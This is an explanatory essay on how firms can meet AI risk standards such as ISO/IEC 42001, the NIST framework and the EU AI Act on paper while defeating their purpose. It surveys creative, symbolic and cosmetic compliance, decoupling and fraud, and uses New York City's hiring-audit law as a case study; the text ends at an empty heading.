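# How firms can satisfy AI risk standards in letter while defeating their purpose

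## What AI risk standards require and how compliance is shown

AI risk standards are written requirements for how organisations should find, assess and reduce the harm their AI systems may cause. Standards bodies and governments write most of them, and the largest AI developers write some for themselves. Firms use documents, test results, monitoring data, audits and certificates to show that they comply. A firm can have any of these without having reduced the risk, so it can satisfy a standard in letter while defeating its purpose.

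TechMed, an example company in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that TechMed has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, but it does not show that any TechMed system is safe, lawful or fair. TechMed can keep a valid certificate even if an unsafe system is no safer after the audit.

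### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC, the two bodies behind most international technical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation runs its processes, not how its products perform. It shares its layout with ISO's standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts thirty-eight controls in the standard's annex, grouped under nine objectives.

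A firm first writes a scope statement that defines which offices, products and activities its management system covers. Within that scope, it assesses the risks of its AI and, separately, the consequences its systems may have for individuals, groups and society. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists controls and gives a reason for adopting or leaving out each one. Because the firm writes all of this itself, an auditor compares its conduct with the standard and, to a large extent, with the firm's own account of what it set out to do.

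Much of the material a firm uses to show compliance may predate its AI. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK implemented the standard for an AI assistant used by its staff. The company first mapped the requirements onto management systems it already ran, notably its information security system, which already included a risk management strategy. It then chose metrics for monitoring the assistant, which the paper presents as a starting point for further measures of performance and safety. This reuse is sensible, and ISO designed the common layout of its standards to allow it, but it also means that a complete set of records can contain fairly little about AI in particular.

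Certification is voluntary. A certification body, a private organisation that audits firms against a standard, examines the records and issues the certificate. A national accreditation body may have recognised the certification body as competent and impartial, and a further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for such auditors. The British certification body BSI says it helped one client, the software firm Umony, define the scope, ran a pre-assessment to find improvements before the formal audit, and then audited in two stages, looking at risk assessment, impact assessment, controls and evidence. A certificate typically lasts three years, and a yearly surveillance audit checks whether the firm still runs the system it described.

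Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making language-model applications accountable, describes the evidence on adoption as thin. Demand seems to be growing. Manimbo and Sigman (2026) report in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that interest surged over the past year, but they write for Schellman, which sells the certificates.

The literature shows unusual agreement on the limits of a certificate. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, says that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. It proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis without changing the auditor's finding. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the standard with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that gives assessors questions about the properties of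 a single system. ISO/IEC 42005 does cover the effects of individual systems on people, but according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), it is guidance and firms cannot be certified for following it.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers working out where a system will operate and whom it may affect, "measure" covers testing for the risks and tracking them, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat first and how.

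A companion profile for generative AI adds risks such as hallucination (false output stated as fact), leaks of trade secrets, and inputs designed to make a model misbehave. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing language models for software engineering, uses ISO/IEC 42001 to rate the maturity of a model's supplier and the NIST documents to rate the model's robustness and security. So the NIST framework can be used to assess the system itself more directly than the ISO standard. But NIST does not certify or audit firms, so a firm can announce that it follows the framework without anyone outside the firm having confirmed it.

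### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act is a law that sets requirements for both the AI system and the organisation. A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Its provider, the firm that develops it and puts it on the market, must also run a quality management system. Before the sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets the requirements. The provider does the assessment alone or brings in a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state.

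*Article 43*, the European Commission's online text of the conformity assessment rule, bases the type of assessment mainly on the field of use. The 2026 amendments have since replaced part of that text for products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and other essential services, policing, migration, courts and elections | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
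| Biometrics, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, a common example of high-risk AI, needs no outside assessor. The Commission may change this by a later act, and in doing so it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm.

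The written procedure for self-assessment is short. Under *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a legal text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which takes the place of the certificate used elsewhere.

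The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out a more thorough procedure, carried out by an outside notified body. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and where relevant it receives full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests of its own. It may inspect the trained model only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The notified body gives a certificate to a provider that passes, then audits it periodically.

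None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were to start applying on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the start to the two dates in the table. Its preamble gives as reasons the late preparation of technical standards and the late arrival of national authorities and assessment bodies. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.)

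The Omnibus also reduced some paperwork. Small and mid-sized firms may submit technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. It also confirmed that a manufacturer does not need to involve a notified body merely because a product contains a high-risk AI component. If the product law lets manufacturers assess their own compliance by applying harmonised standards, they may still do so, provided they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

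The European Commission requests harmonised standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, any firm that follows it has a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no such presumption.

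EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, is so far the only standard cited for the purposes of the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC had by then missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists the remaining standards as still in development. They include the ones that deal most directly with how a system behaves. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a status report from July, the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public comment, while those on bias and data quality had not reached that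 stage.

The first part of the Act for which a firm can claim the presumption is therefore the part about how the firm organises itself. The standards that would let a maker of emotion-recognition software assess itself do not exist. If the high-risk rules applied today, the maker would have to go to a notified body, unless the Commission had issued common specifications in place of those standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to be more open about how the missing standards are being developed.

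### The frameworks of frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also write their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks typically name the dangerous abilities the company will test for, like helping with biological weapons, and the safeguards it will have in place if a model shows them. The company chooses the thresholds and can revise them.

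These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some are now required by law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish one. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic", or society-wide, risks. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers may show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which includes writing a Safety and Security Framework.

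DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's technology department, describes some of what the framework must contain. The framework must specify who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The Code also calls for these people to have adequate staff, money and computing power, and for a "healthy risk culture". The report turns the allocation of responsibilities into a detailed checklist. An outsider can verify from an organisation chart that somebody holds each responsibility, but a healthy culture is much harder to verify. The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard would, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

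### From purpose to certificate

These instruments differ in legal force, but compliance with any of them runs through much the same chain. Somebody has a purpose, such as protecting people from a faulty system. A drafting body turns the purpose into a requirement. The firm produces evidence that it meets the requirement, someone checks the evidence, and the check ends in a certificate or another short statement of approval. Buyers, regulators and the public then rely on that statement, usually without seeing what lies behind it. (The NIST framework leaves out the official check and the certificate, so people rely on the firm's word.)

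ISO/IEC 42001 includes a duty to assess a system's impact on the people it affects. NIST places this duty under "map", and the AI Act imposes a version of it on certain deployers, including banks that score borrowers. In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells a credit-scoring model to banks and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The purpose is that nobody should lose a loan because of an error or prejudice in the score. The standard requires the firm to run a process for assessing consequences and keep the results on file. It sets no limit on harm, because it names no error rate or gap between groups of applicants at which the firm must hold the product back.

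Next, compliance staff and engineers meet to produce the firm's evidence. They list loan applicants as an affected group, record "wrongful refusal" as a possible harm, rate it medium, and name human review as the safeguard. This exercise can be useful, because someone may notice for the first time that recent immigrants have almost no credit history for the model to use. But the file will omit any group that nobody in the meeting thought of, and the "medium" rating may be based on a measured error rate or a guess. If the engineers later retrain the model, the document will describe the old version until someone updates it.

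The auditor then reads the procedure, picks some assessments from the file and talks to the people who signed them, to check whether the firm did what the standard and its own procedure require. A wrong assessment can pass if it is complete and on time. Under the AI Act, credit scoring is one of the uses that providers assess themselves, so the provider checks its own file. The bank's separate assessment of fundamental rights may also draw on earlier work. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to a data protection assessment they have already made, and requires the Commission's AI Office to design a questionnaire for the rest. This spares the bank duplicate work if the earlier assessment was thorough, but any gap in it carries over to the new one.

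The certificate lists the firm, the standard, the scope and the expiry date. The "medium" rating, any doubts behind it and the reasons for omitting controls stay in the firm's records. A careful buyer can ask for these details and check whether the scope covers the product being sold.

Many buyers will not check what a certificate covers. *Global AI Governance Overview* lists procurement and reassurance of stakeholders among the uses of a certificate, and a purchasing form may have room only for a yes or a no. Descriptions of a certificate also often claim more than the audit established. BSI writes that Umony, with its certified management system, "can evidence responsible AI", which is a much broader claim than a finding about how a firm runs its processes. In the credit-scoring example, the bank may believe that an independent expert has examined the score, even though nobody has lied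 or hidden anything. The loan applicant, whom the requirement is meant to protect, will probably never hear of the certificate.

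## How conduct can match a rule and miss its purpose

In the credit-scoring example, the bank gained false confidence in a model although nobody had lied. Other firms create false confidence on purpose, and a few forge their documents. Scholars of law and organisations have different names for these cases, and the distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better drafting won't stop forgery, for example, and a fraud investigation won't help a firm that carefully follows a useless procedure.

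Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the firm broke a rule, whether it said anything false, and whether its conduct served the rule's purpose. Suppose a law requires software suppliers to manage the risk of bias in any model that "scores" loan applicants, and to test each model before release. A supplier can go wrong under this law in at least six ways.

### Creative compliance

Creative compliance means arranging conduct to meet the wording of a rule, or to fall outside it, while defeating its purpose. The supplier could replace its scores with five coloured bands and argue that a band is not a score. Banks would treat a red band just as they treated a low score. The supplier would not have lied or, if its reading of the law is right, broken any rule, but applicants would have lost the test meant to protect them.

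The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet developed the idea over some 25 years of interviews with bankers, lawyers, accountants and regulators. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, describes how lawyers search a rule for definitions, thresholds and exemptions. They then restructure a transaction so that its legal form gets favourable treatment under the rule while its economic effect stays the same. This often creates a new problem under another rule, such as a tax, so they add another company or country to the structure. McBarnet argues that much of the complexity that people blamed for the 2008 banking crisis came from this kind of work. Precise rules are the easiest to get round because a firm can show that it stayed within their exact limits.

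Before it collapsed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used a threshold in a US accounting rule to temporarily remove assets from its balance sheet. *The Arbitrage of Truth* (Widen, 2012) explains the technique, known as Repo 105. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon afterwards. This is in effect a loan, and accountants normally record it as one. But the rule allowed a bank to record a sale if the securities were worth at least 105% of the cash. Just before the end of a reporting period, Lehman handed over securities above that threshold, took them off its balance sheet and used the cash to repay other short-term debt. It bought the securities back once the period had closed. These transactions removed up to about $50 billion from the balance sheet.

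A hypothetical bank with 1,000 in assets and 40 of its own capital has a leverage ratio of 25. If it takes a net 100 of assets off its books and repays 100 of debt, it reports assets of 900 and a ratio of 22.5. It looks safer to investors, although it has promised to take the assets back within days.

Lehman maintained that the transactions were not illegal, and it had legal advice that they counted as sales under UK law. Widen distinguishes such cases from the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who knew he was breaking the law. It is less clear whether Lehman said anything false. Lehman could argue that each transaction was a sale, but its accounts as a whole were misleading about its debts. Widen uses the phrase "concealment without misstatement" for the derivatives that Greece used to disguise its borrowing, and it also fits Lehman's accounts.

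Tightening a rule may only lead firms to look for another way around it. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, US standard setters tried to force more of these hidden vehicles onto balance sheets. McBarnet quotes a 2003 document in which an international bank searched the new wording for ways around it. The rule depended on who held most of a vehicle's "variable interests". The bank's self-described "holy grail" was a way of measuring those interests that would let it spread them among many parties without spreading the real risks and benefits.

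### Symbolic compliance and decoupling

A firm can also leave its product unchanged and practise symbolic compliance, which means adopting offices, policies and procedures that signal attention to a rule but change little in practice. The supplier might set up a responsible AI committee that reviews every model but cannot stop a release. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) lists advisory committees without a veto and unenforced ethical principles among its examples.

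The idea comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American employers. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it, so employers decided what compliance meant, wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that many of these measures are largely symbolic. Nearly every company now has an antidiscrimination policy, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented in senior jobs and tend to earn less. Those gaps have other causes too, so they are not enough on their own to show that the policies are empty. Edelman also found that judges came to accept the policies as signs of fair treatment.

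The law professor Kimberly Krawiec reviewed the book in *Let's Talk* (2019) and picked out three conditions that Edelman links to symbolic compliance:

- **The law is ambiguous.** Employers have to decide what it requires of them.
- **There is no clear measure of outcomes.** It is then hard for anyone to show that an employer decided badly.
- **Intermediaries interpret the law.** Lawyers, consultants and personnel managers tell employers what other employers do, and a common answer spreads.

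Edelman gave a slightly different list in an earlier article, from 1992. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, that list consisted of ambiguity, rules about procedures, and weak enforcement.

AI management standards fit both lists rather well. ISO/IEC 42001 covers procedures and sets no limit on harm, and firms often learn what it means from consultants and certification bodies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, suggests that the pattern Edelman described may already be emerging in companies' responsible AI work. It found many firms creating roles, committees and documents, which is consistent with both symbolic compliance and a sincere early effort.

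Decoupling is a related, older idea. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from their daily work. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a firm does not do what its policy says. For instance, the supplier's policy requires a bias test before every release, but its engineers skip the test when they are behind schedule. In means–ends decoupling, the firm follows its policy but does not get the intended result. For example, the supplier tests every model for differences by sex and age, but the people wrongly turned down are mostly recent immigrants.

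Research on AI ethics often uses "decoupling" only for the gap between policy and practice, as *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) does. That gap is fairly easy to observe from inside a firm. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation with a dedicated governance team and well-structured procedures for responsible AI (RAI). Other staff largely ignored the assessment templates. One team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. A client who received the late templates would have had trouble telling them from templates that had shaped the design.

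Means–ends decoupling is harder to notice because every record can be true. The supplier ran its tests, and the models passed them. Someone would have to count wrongful refusals among immigrants to find the problem, and the people who designed the tests may sincerely believe it doesn't exist.

### Cosmetic compliance and fraud

US law often reduces a company's liability for misconduct if the company can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct and staff training. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that companies can exploit this because the outward signs of a good programme are easy to copy, and courts and regulators find it hard to judge whether a programme works, especially after the event. A company that profits from illegal conduct can therefore continue it and use the programme to lower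 the penalty. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, though she wrote that most managers are no doubt sincere about preventing it. Sincere managers also pay for these programmes, because they can't risk having less to show a court than their competitors.

Cosmetic compliance overlaps with symbolic compliance and looks much like it from outside. Krawiec's case differs in that the firm commits an offence and its compliance programme shields it from the consequences. The supplier might know that its model illegally disadvantages an ethnic group, keep selling it because banks like the low default rate, and produce its training records as a defence when an applicant sues.

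In the simpler case of fraud, the supplier invents its test results, or tests one model and submits the results as another's. This is still fraud if the untested model turns out to be fair.

| What the supplier does | Did it break a rule? | Did it say anything false? | Did it serve the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative compliance: replaces scores with bands | Not on its own reading | No, but it may mislead | No |
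| Symbolic compliance: sets up a powerless committee | Hard to say, since "manage" is vague | Not necessarily | Barely |
| Policy–practice decoupling: skips its tests | Yes | Yes, if it reports having run them | No |
| Means–ends decoupling: tests for the wrong groups | Probably not | No | No |
| Cosmetic compliance: discriminates behind a compliance programme | Yes, the ban on discrimination | Yes, if it knowingly calls the programme effective | No |
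| Fraud: invents test results | Yes | Yes | Only by luck |

Gaming is any deliberate conduct that wins approval under a standard without delivering the quality the standard is meant to secure. Creative compliance, cosmetic compliance and fraud are gaming when they win approval this way. Symbolic compliance and decoupling are gaming only if someone intended them, and a bad outcome alone does not prove intent.

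### How rewards can crowd out real work

Even an honest firm can come to focus on paperwork. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, illustrates the problem for AI standards.

A firm's staff divide their time between real risk work, *r*, and paperwork, *d*. Both draw on the same people, and each extra hour costs more than the last, so the total cost is (r + d)²/2. An outside assessor can't observe the real work directly. The assessor sees only evidence, which responds strongly to paperwork and weakly to real work, and the firm earns 10 for each unit of it. The firm's gain is therefore:

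10 × (0.1r + d) − (r + d)²/2

An hour of real work earns the firm 1 and an hour of paperwork earns it 10, but both cost the same, so the firm does no real work. It adds paperwork until the next hour would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 10 units (d = 10). If the assessor doubles the reward, so that an hour of paperwork earns 20, the firm produces 20 units of paperwork and still does no real work.

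Suppose the assessor finds better evidence, which responds to real work with a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.1. An hour of real work then earns 12, compared with 10 for paperwork, so the firm switches entirely to real work (r = 12, d = 0). It switches once the weight passes 1. Below that point, a larger reward doesn't change the amount of real work.

Rewarding weak evidence can even reduce the real work a firm does. If real work in the weak-evidence example is also worth 5 an hour to the firm itself, perhaps because it prevents lawsuits, the firm would choose r = 5 and d = 0 with no outside reward. With the reward of 10, an hour of real work earns 6 and an hour of paperwork earns 10, so the firm drops the real work it was already doing. Holmström and Milgrom likewise concluded that weak incentives can be better than strong ones when an important task is hard to measure.

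These results are so stark because the two tasks compete for the same staff. If separate teams did them, at a cost of r²/2 + d²/2, the firm in the first example would choose r = 1 and d = 10, and a larger reward would increase both. The danger is therefore greatest in firms where the people who investigate risks also have to write the reports. The example also treats paperwork as worthless, but it is often useful because writing an assessment can reveal a problem.

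### Vendors, deployers and proxy compliance

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a vendor that sells an AI system, a customer that deploys it, and a regulator that can punish harm only when there is evidence.

The vendor first chooses how open to make its system to auditing and how much to spend on mitigation, or reducing the chance of harm. The deployer adopts the system if its auditability reaches a fixed minimum, such as a procurement or certification requirement, and then decides how closely to monitor it. Greater auditability and closer monitoring both make evidence of harm more likely to emerge.

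The vendor is only as open as the minimum requires, because further openness would win it no more customers, cost money and give the regulator more evidence against it. How much it spends on mitigation depends on the penalty it expects, and lock-in lowers that penalty. A deployer that has built its work around the system can't easily leave or demand compensation, so it gains little from evidence of harm and monitors less. Less evidence then emerges, so the vendor expects smaller penalties and spends less on mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible minimum but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

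In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% without mitigation, and the best choice for society is to eliminate it entirely. When switching is costly and there is no independent audit, the vendor reduces the chance of harm only to 37%. Making switching much easier lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent auditing lowers it to zero. The auditing is decisive here, because less than half as much would have been enough to eliminate the risk, however locked in the deployer was.

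The numbers are illustrative, and the model covers a single vendor with no competitors and no reputation to lose. Its most important assumption is that the deployer adopts any system that meets the auditability minimum, even though it can see how much mitigation the vendor has done. The vendor therefore never loses a sale for being unsafe, which helps explain why it stops at the minimum. The assumption is realistic for a buyer who checks only whether a system is certified, but much less so for a hospital or bank with its own technical staff.

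A higher minimum does increase mitigation in this model, whereas extra paperwork achieved nothing in the multitask example. The results differ because Burnat and Davidson's auditability helps outsiders discover harm, while the paperwork in the multitask example only wins approval. An audit may also only win approval. Burnat and Davidson warn that a ceremonial audit, or one by an auditor that the vendor has captured, adds little to the vendor's risk of punishment.

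### Whether a rule has a fixed purpose

All of this assumes that a rule has a purpose against which people can judge a firm's conduct. The legal scholar Sol Picciotto disputes this in *Constructing Compliance* (2005), a working paper on tax law. He objects to McBarnet's formula of keeping the letter and avoiding the spirit, because it implies that everyone already understands the rule the same way.

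Picciotto gives several reasons to doubt that rules have a stable, agreed meaning. Words take their meaning from use, and different groups use them differently. Rules are also general, so somebody has to decide how they apply to a particular case. That decision depends on what the person thinks the rule is for, and people with different values can reach different answers in good faith. In his account, regulators, firms, advisers and courts work out what a rule requires by dealing with one another. Until then, a firm can honestly believe that it complies while the regulator thinks it is avoiding the rule. Howse and Teitel (2010), in *Beyond Compliance*, make a similar complaint about studies of international law, which they say assume a stable, agreed meaning that doesn't exist.

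Picciotto's main example is the Vestey family, who imported meat into Britain. In 1915 the Vestey brothers moved their headquarters to Argentina to avoid British wartime taxes on their worldwide business. William Vestey told a royal commission that his American competitors paid almost no British tax, and that he wanted "equality of taxation with the foreigner, and nothing else". When the government did not assure him of this, the brothers set up a trust in Paris to receive rents from their overseas properties. Parliament passed laws against such trusts in 1936 and 1938, and the tax authority billed the brothers £4 million. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sided with the family in 1949 and again in 1979. Picciotto thinks the authority lost because it could not convincingly explain why Britain should tax income earned abroad. He thinks "game-playing" may be the wrong name for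 such a dispute, since the players of a game agree on its rules.

The case shows that the purpose of a tax can be in real dispute, but it is weaker evidence that the judges found the family's position fair. In 1949 they relied partly on a very literal reading of the statute, which referred to the power of "a person", in the singular, while the brothers held their power over the trust jointly.

The objection applies with some force to AI. Under Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, the law should protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but also promote the uptake of AI and support innovation. A firm that chooses the cheaper of two permitted procedures can appeal to uptake and innovation. The term "bias" is also ambiguous. One supplier of a lending model may aim for equal approval rates across groups, and another for equal rates of wrongful refusal. If the groups repay loans at different rates,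 a model usually can't achieve both. A critic's preference for the other measure doesn't show that the supplier is gaming the law.

Even so, the distinction between letter and purpose largely holds. Picciotto himself accepts that some rules are less open to interpretation than others. A drink-driving law that sets a blood-alcohol level leaves less to argue about than one that refers to a driver's capacity to drive. People can also agree that a case defeats a rule's purpose without agreeing on everything the rule is for. For example, people with different views of what fair lending requires would all reject invented test results.

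A firm's own words can also help show whether it understood a rule's purpose. McBarnet concedes that people do not always agree on the spirit of a law, but the bankers and lawyers she interviewed knew roughly what regulators wanted. They described their work as "sailing close to the wind" and were sometimes surprised when regulators allowed it. Picciotto's later work comes somewhat closer to McBarnet's view. Miola and Picciotto (2021) use the term "creative compliance" and stress that clients who can afford elite lawyers have more say in what a rule comes to mean.

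A practical test is whether a firm can defend its conduct to the rule's enforcers by reference to the rule's aim. The supplier that equalises wrongful refusals can do this, even if it doesn't persuade everyone. The supplier that swapped scores for bands can only argue about the word "score", which doesn't address bias. Picciotto and McBarnet both favour laws that would make firms give this kind of defence, by placing general principles above the detailed rules. But such principles have little effect unless enforcers are willing to use them. British company law required accounts to give a "true and fair view", and the head of the accounting standards board said that this requirement should override the detailed rules. When McBarnet and a colleague studied the panel that enforced the standards, they found no case in which it had used the principle to reject accounts that followed the rules.

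## Deciding which systems the rules cover

A firm that decides a rule does not cover its system can skip every later compliance step, including the risk file, testing, audit and certificate. Often nobody checks that decision, because auditors and regulators mostly look at the systems that firms bring to them. Scope is therefore the easiest place to comply only in letter. Wrongly excluded systems are hard to identify because every rule has limits, and plenty of software correctly falls outside them.

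### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers "automated employment decision tools", software that helps screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the tool's results by sex and ethnicity, post a summary on its website, and warn candidates ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish results that show severe bias and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

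The original proposal for New York City's law on automated hiring tools would have covered most such tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The final law covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies solely on its score, tag or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

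This test depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. Suppose two employers rent the same ranking tool. One interviews the fifty applicants with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. At the other, recruiters see the scores next to each CV, and the written procedure gives the score no more weight than experience or education. That employer needs no audit if its recruiters follow the procedure. But an outsider can't see how much weight they give the score, and the recruiters may not know themselves, so an employer could avoid an audit by rewriting its procedure. The supplier that swapped scores for coloured bands would gain nothing here, because the rules also cover tags and classifications.

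In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied what employers did with this freedom. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the web pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

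The sample leaned towards professional jobs because most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But the employers' replies suggest that much of the missing disclosure was due to employers deciding that the law did not cover them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Public audits were still rare a year later, when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

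### What a missing audit means

No report was found for about 95% of the employers, but the data can't show whether they broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance and can't tell whether the firm had to comply. A job seeker who finds no report on an employer's website can't tell why it is missing. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report where nobody can find it, or be hiding a bad result.

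Researchers can't calculate a rate of non-compliance because they don't know how many of the 391 employers use a covered tool. They can count only the employers that decided the rules cover them. If 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, the 18 reports would mean that 90% of those employers had published an audit. If 300 did, the figure would be 6%.

The same uncertainty makes the published results hard to interpret. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. The tools on the market may treat groups that evenly, but employers may also be publishing good results and withholding bad ones.

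Wright and colleagues suspect selective posting is part of the explanation. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers, who note that it may have stopped using such tools in New York.

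None of this proves that employers post audits selectively, but an employer with a bad result has a strong motive to withhold it. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. Withholding it risks a city penalty of at most $547,500 a year, by the researchers' calculation, and a lawyer may advise that this is the smaller risk. An employer that withholds the audit and keeps using a covered tool breaks the law, but outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that has no tool.

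### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

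DCWP had picked the 32 companies from lists of published audits, so all of them had already treated themselves as covered. The review could therefore find poor audits but not employers that had wrongly decided they needed none. To find those employers, the agency relied on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Applicants have little reason to complain about a tool they don't know exists. Applicants who did try to complain may not have got through, since the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

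DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because an agency that waits for complaints under this law would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office, which it had not done consistently when deciding whether a tool was covered. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why it received so few complaints.

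The agency has since become more aggressive. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities, and the firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. The definition of a covered tool appears not to have changed. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described the same duties in August, when it still called enforcement "quiet".

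### The scope of a certificate

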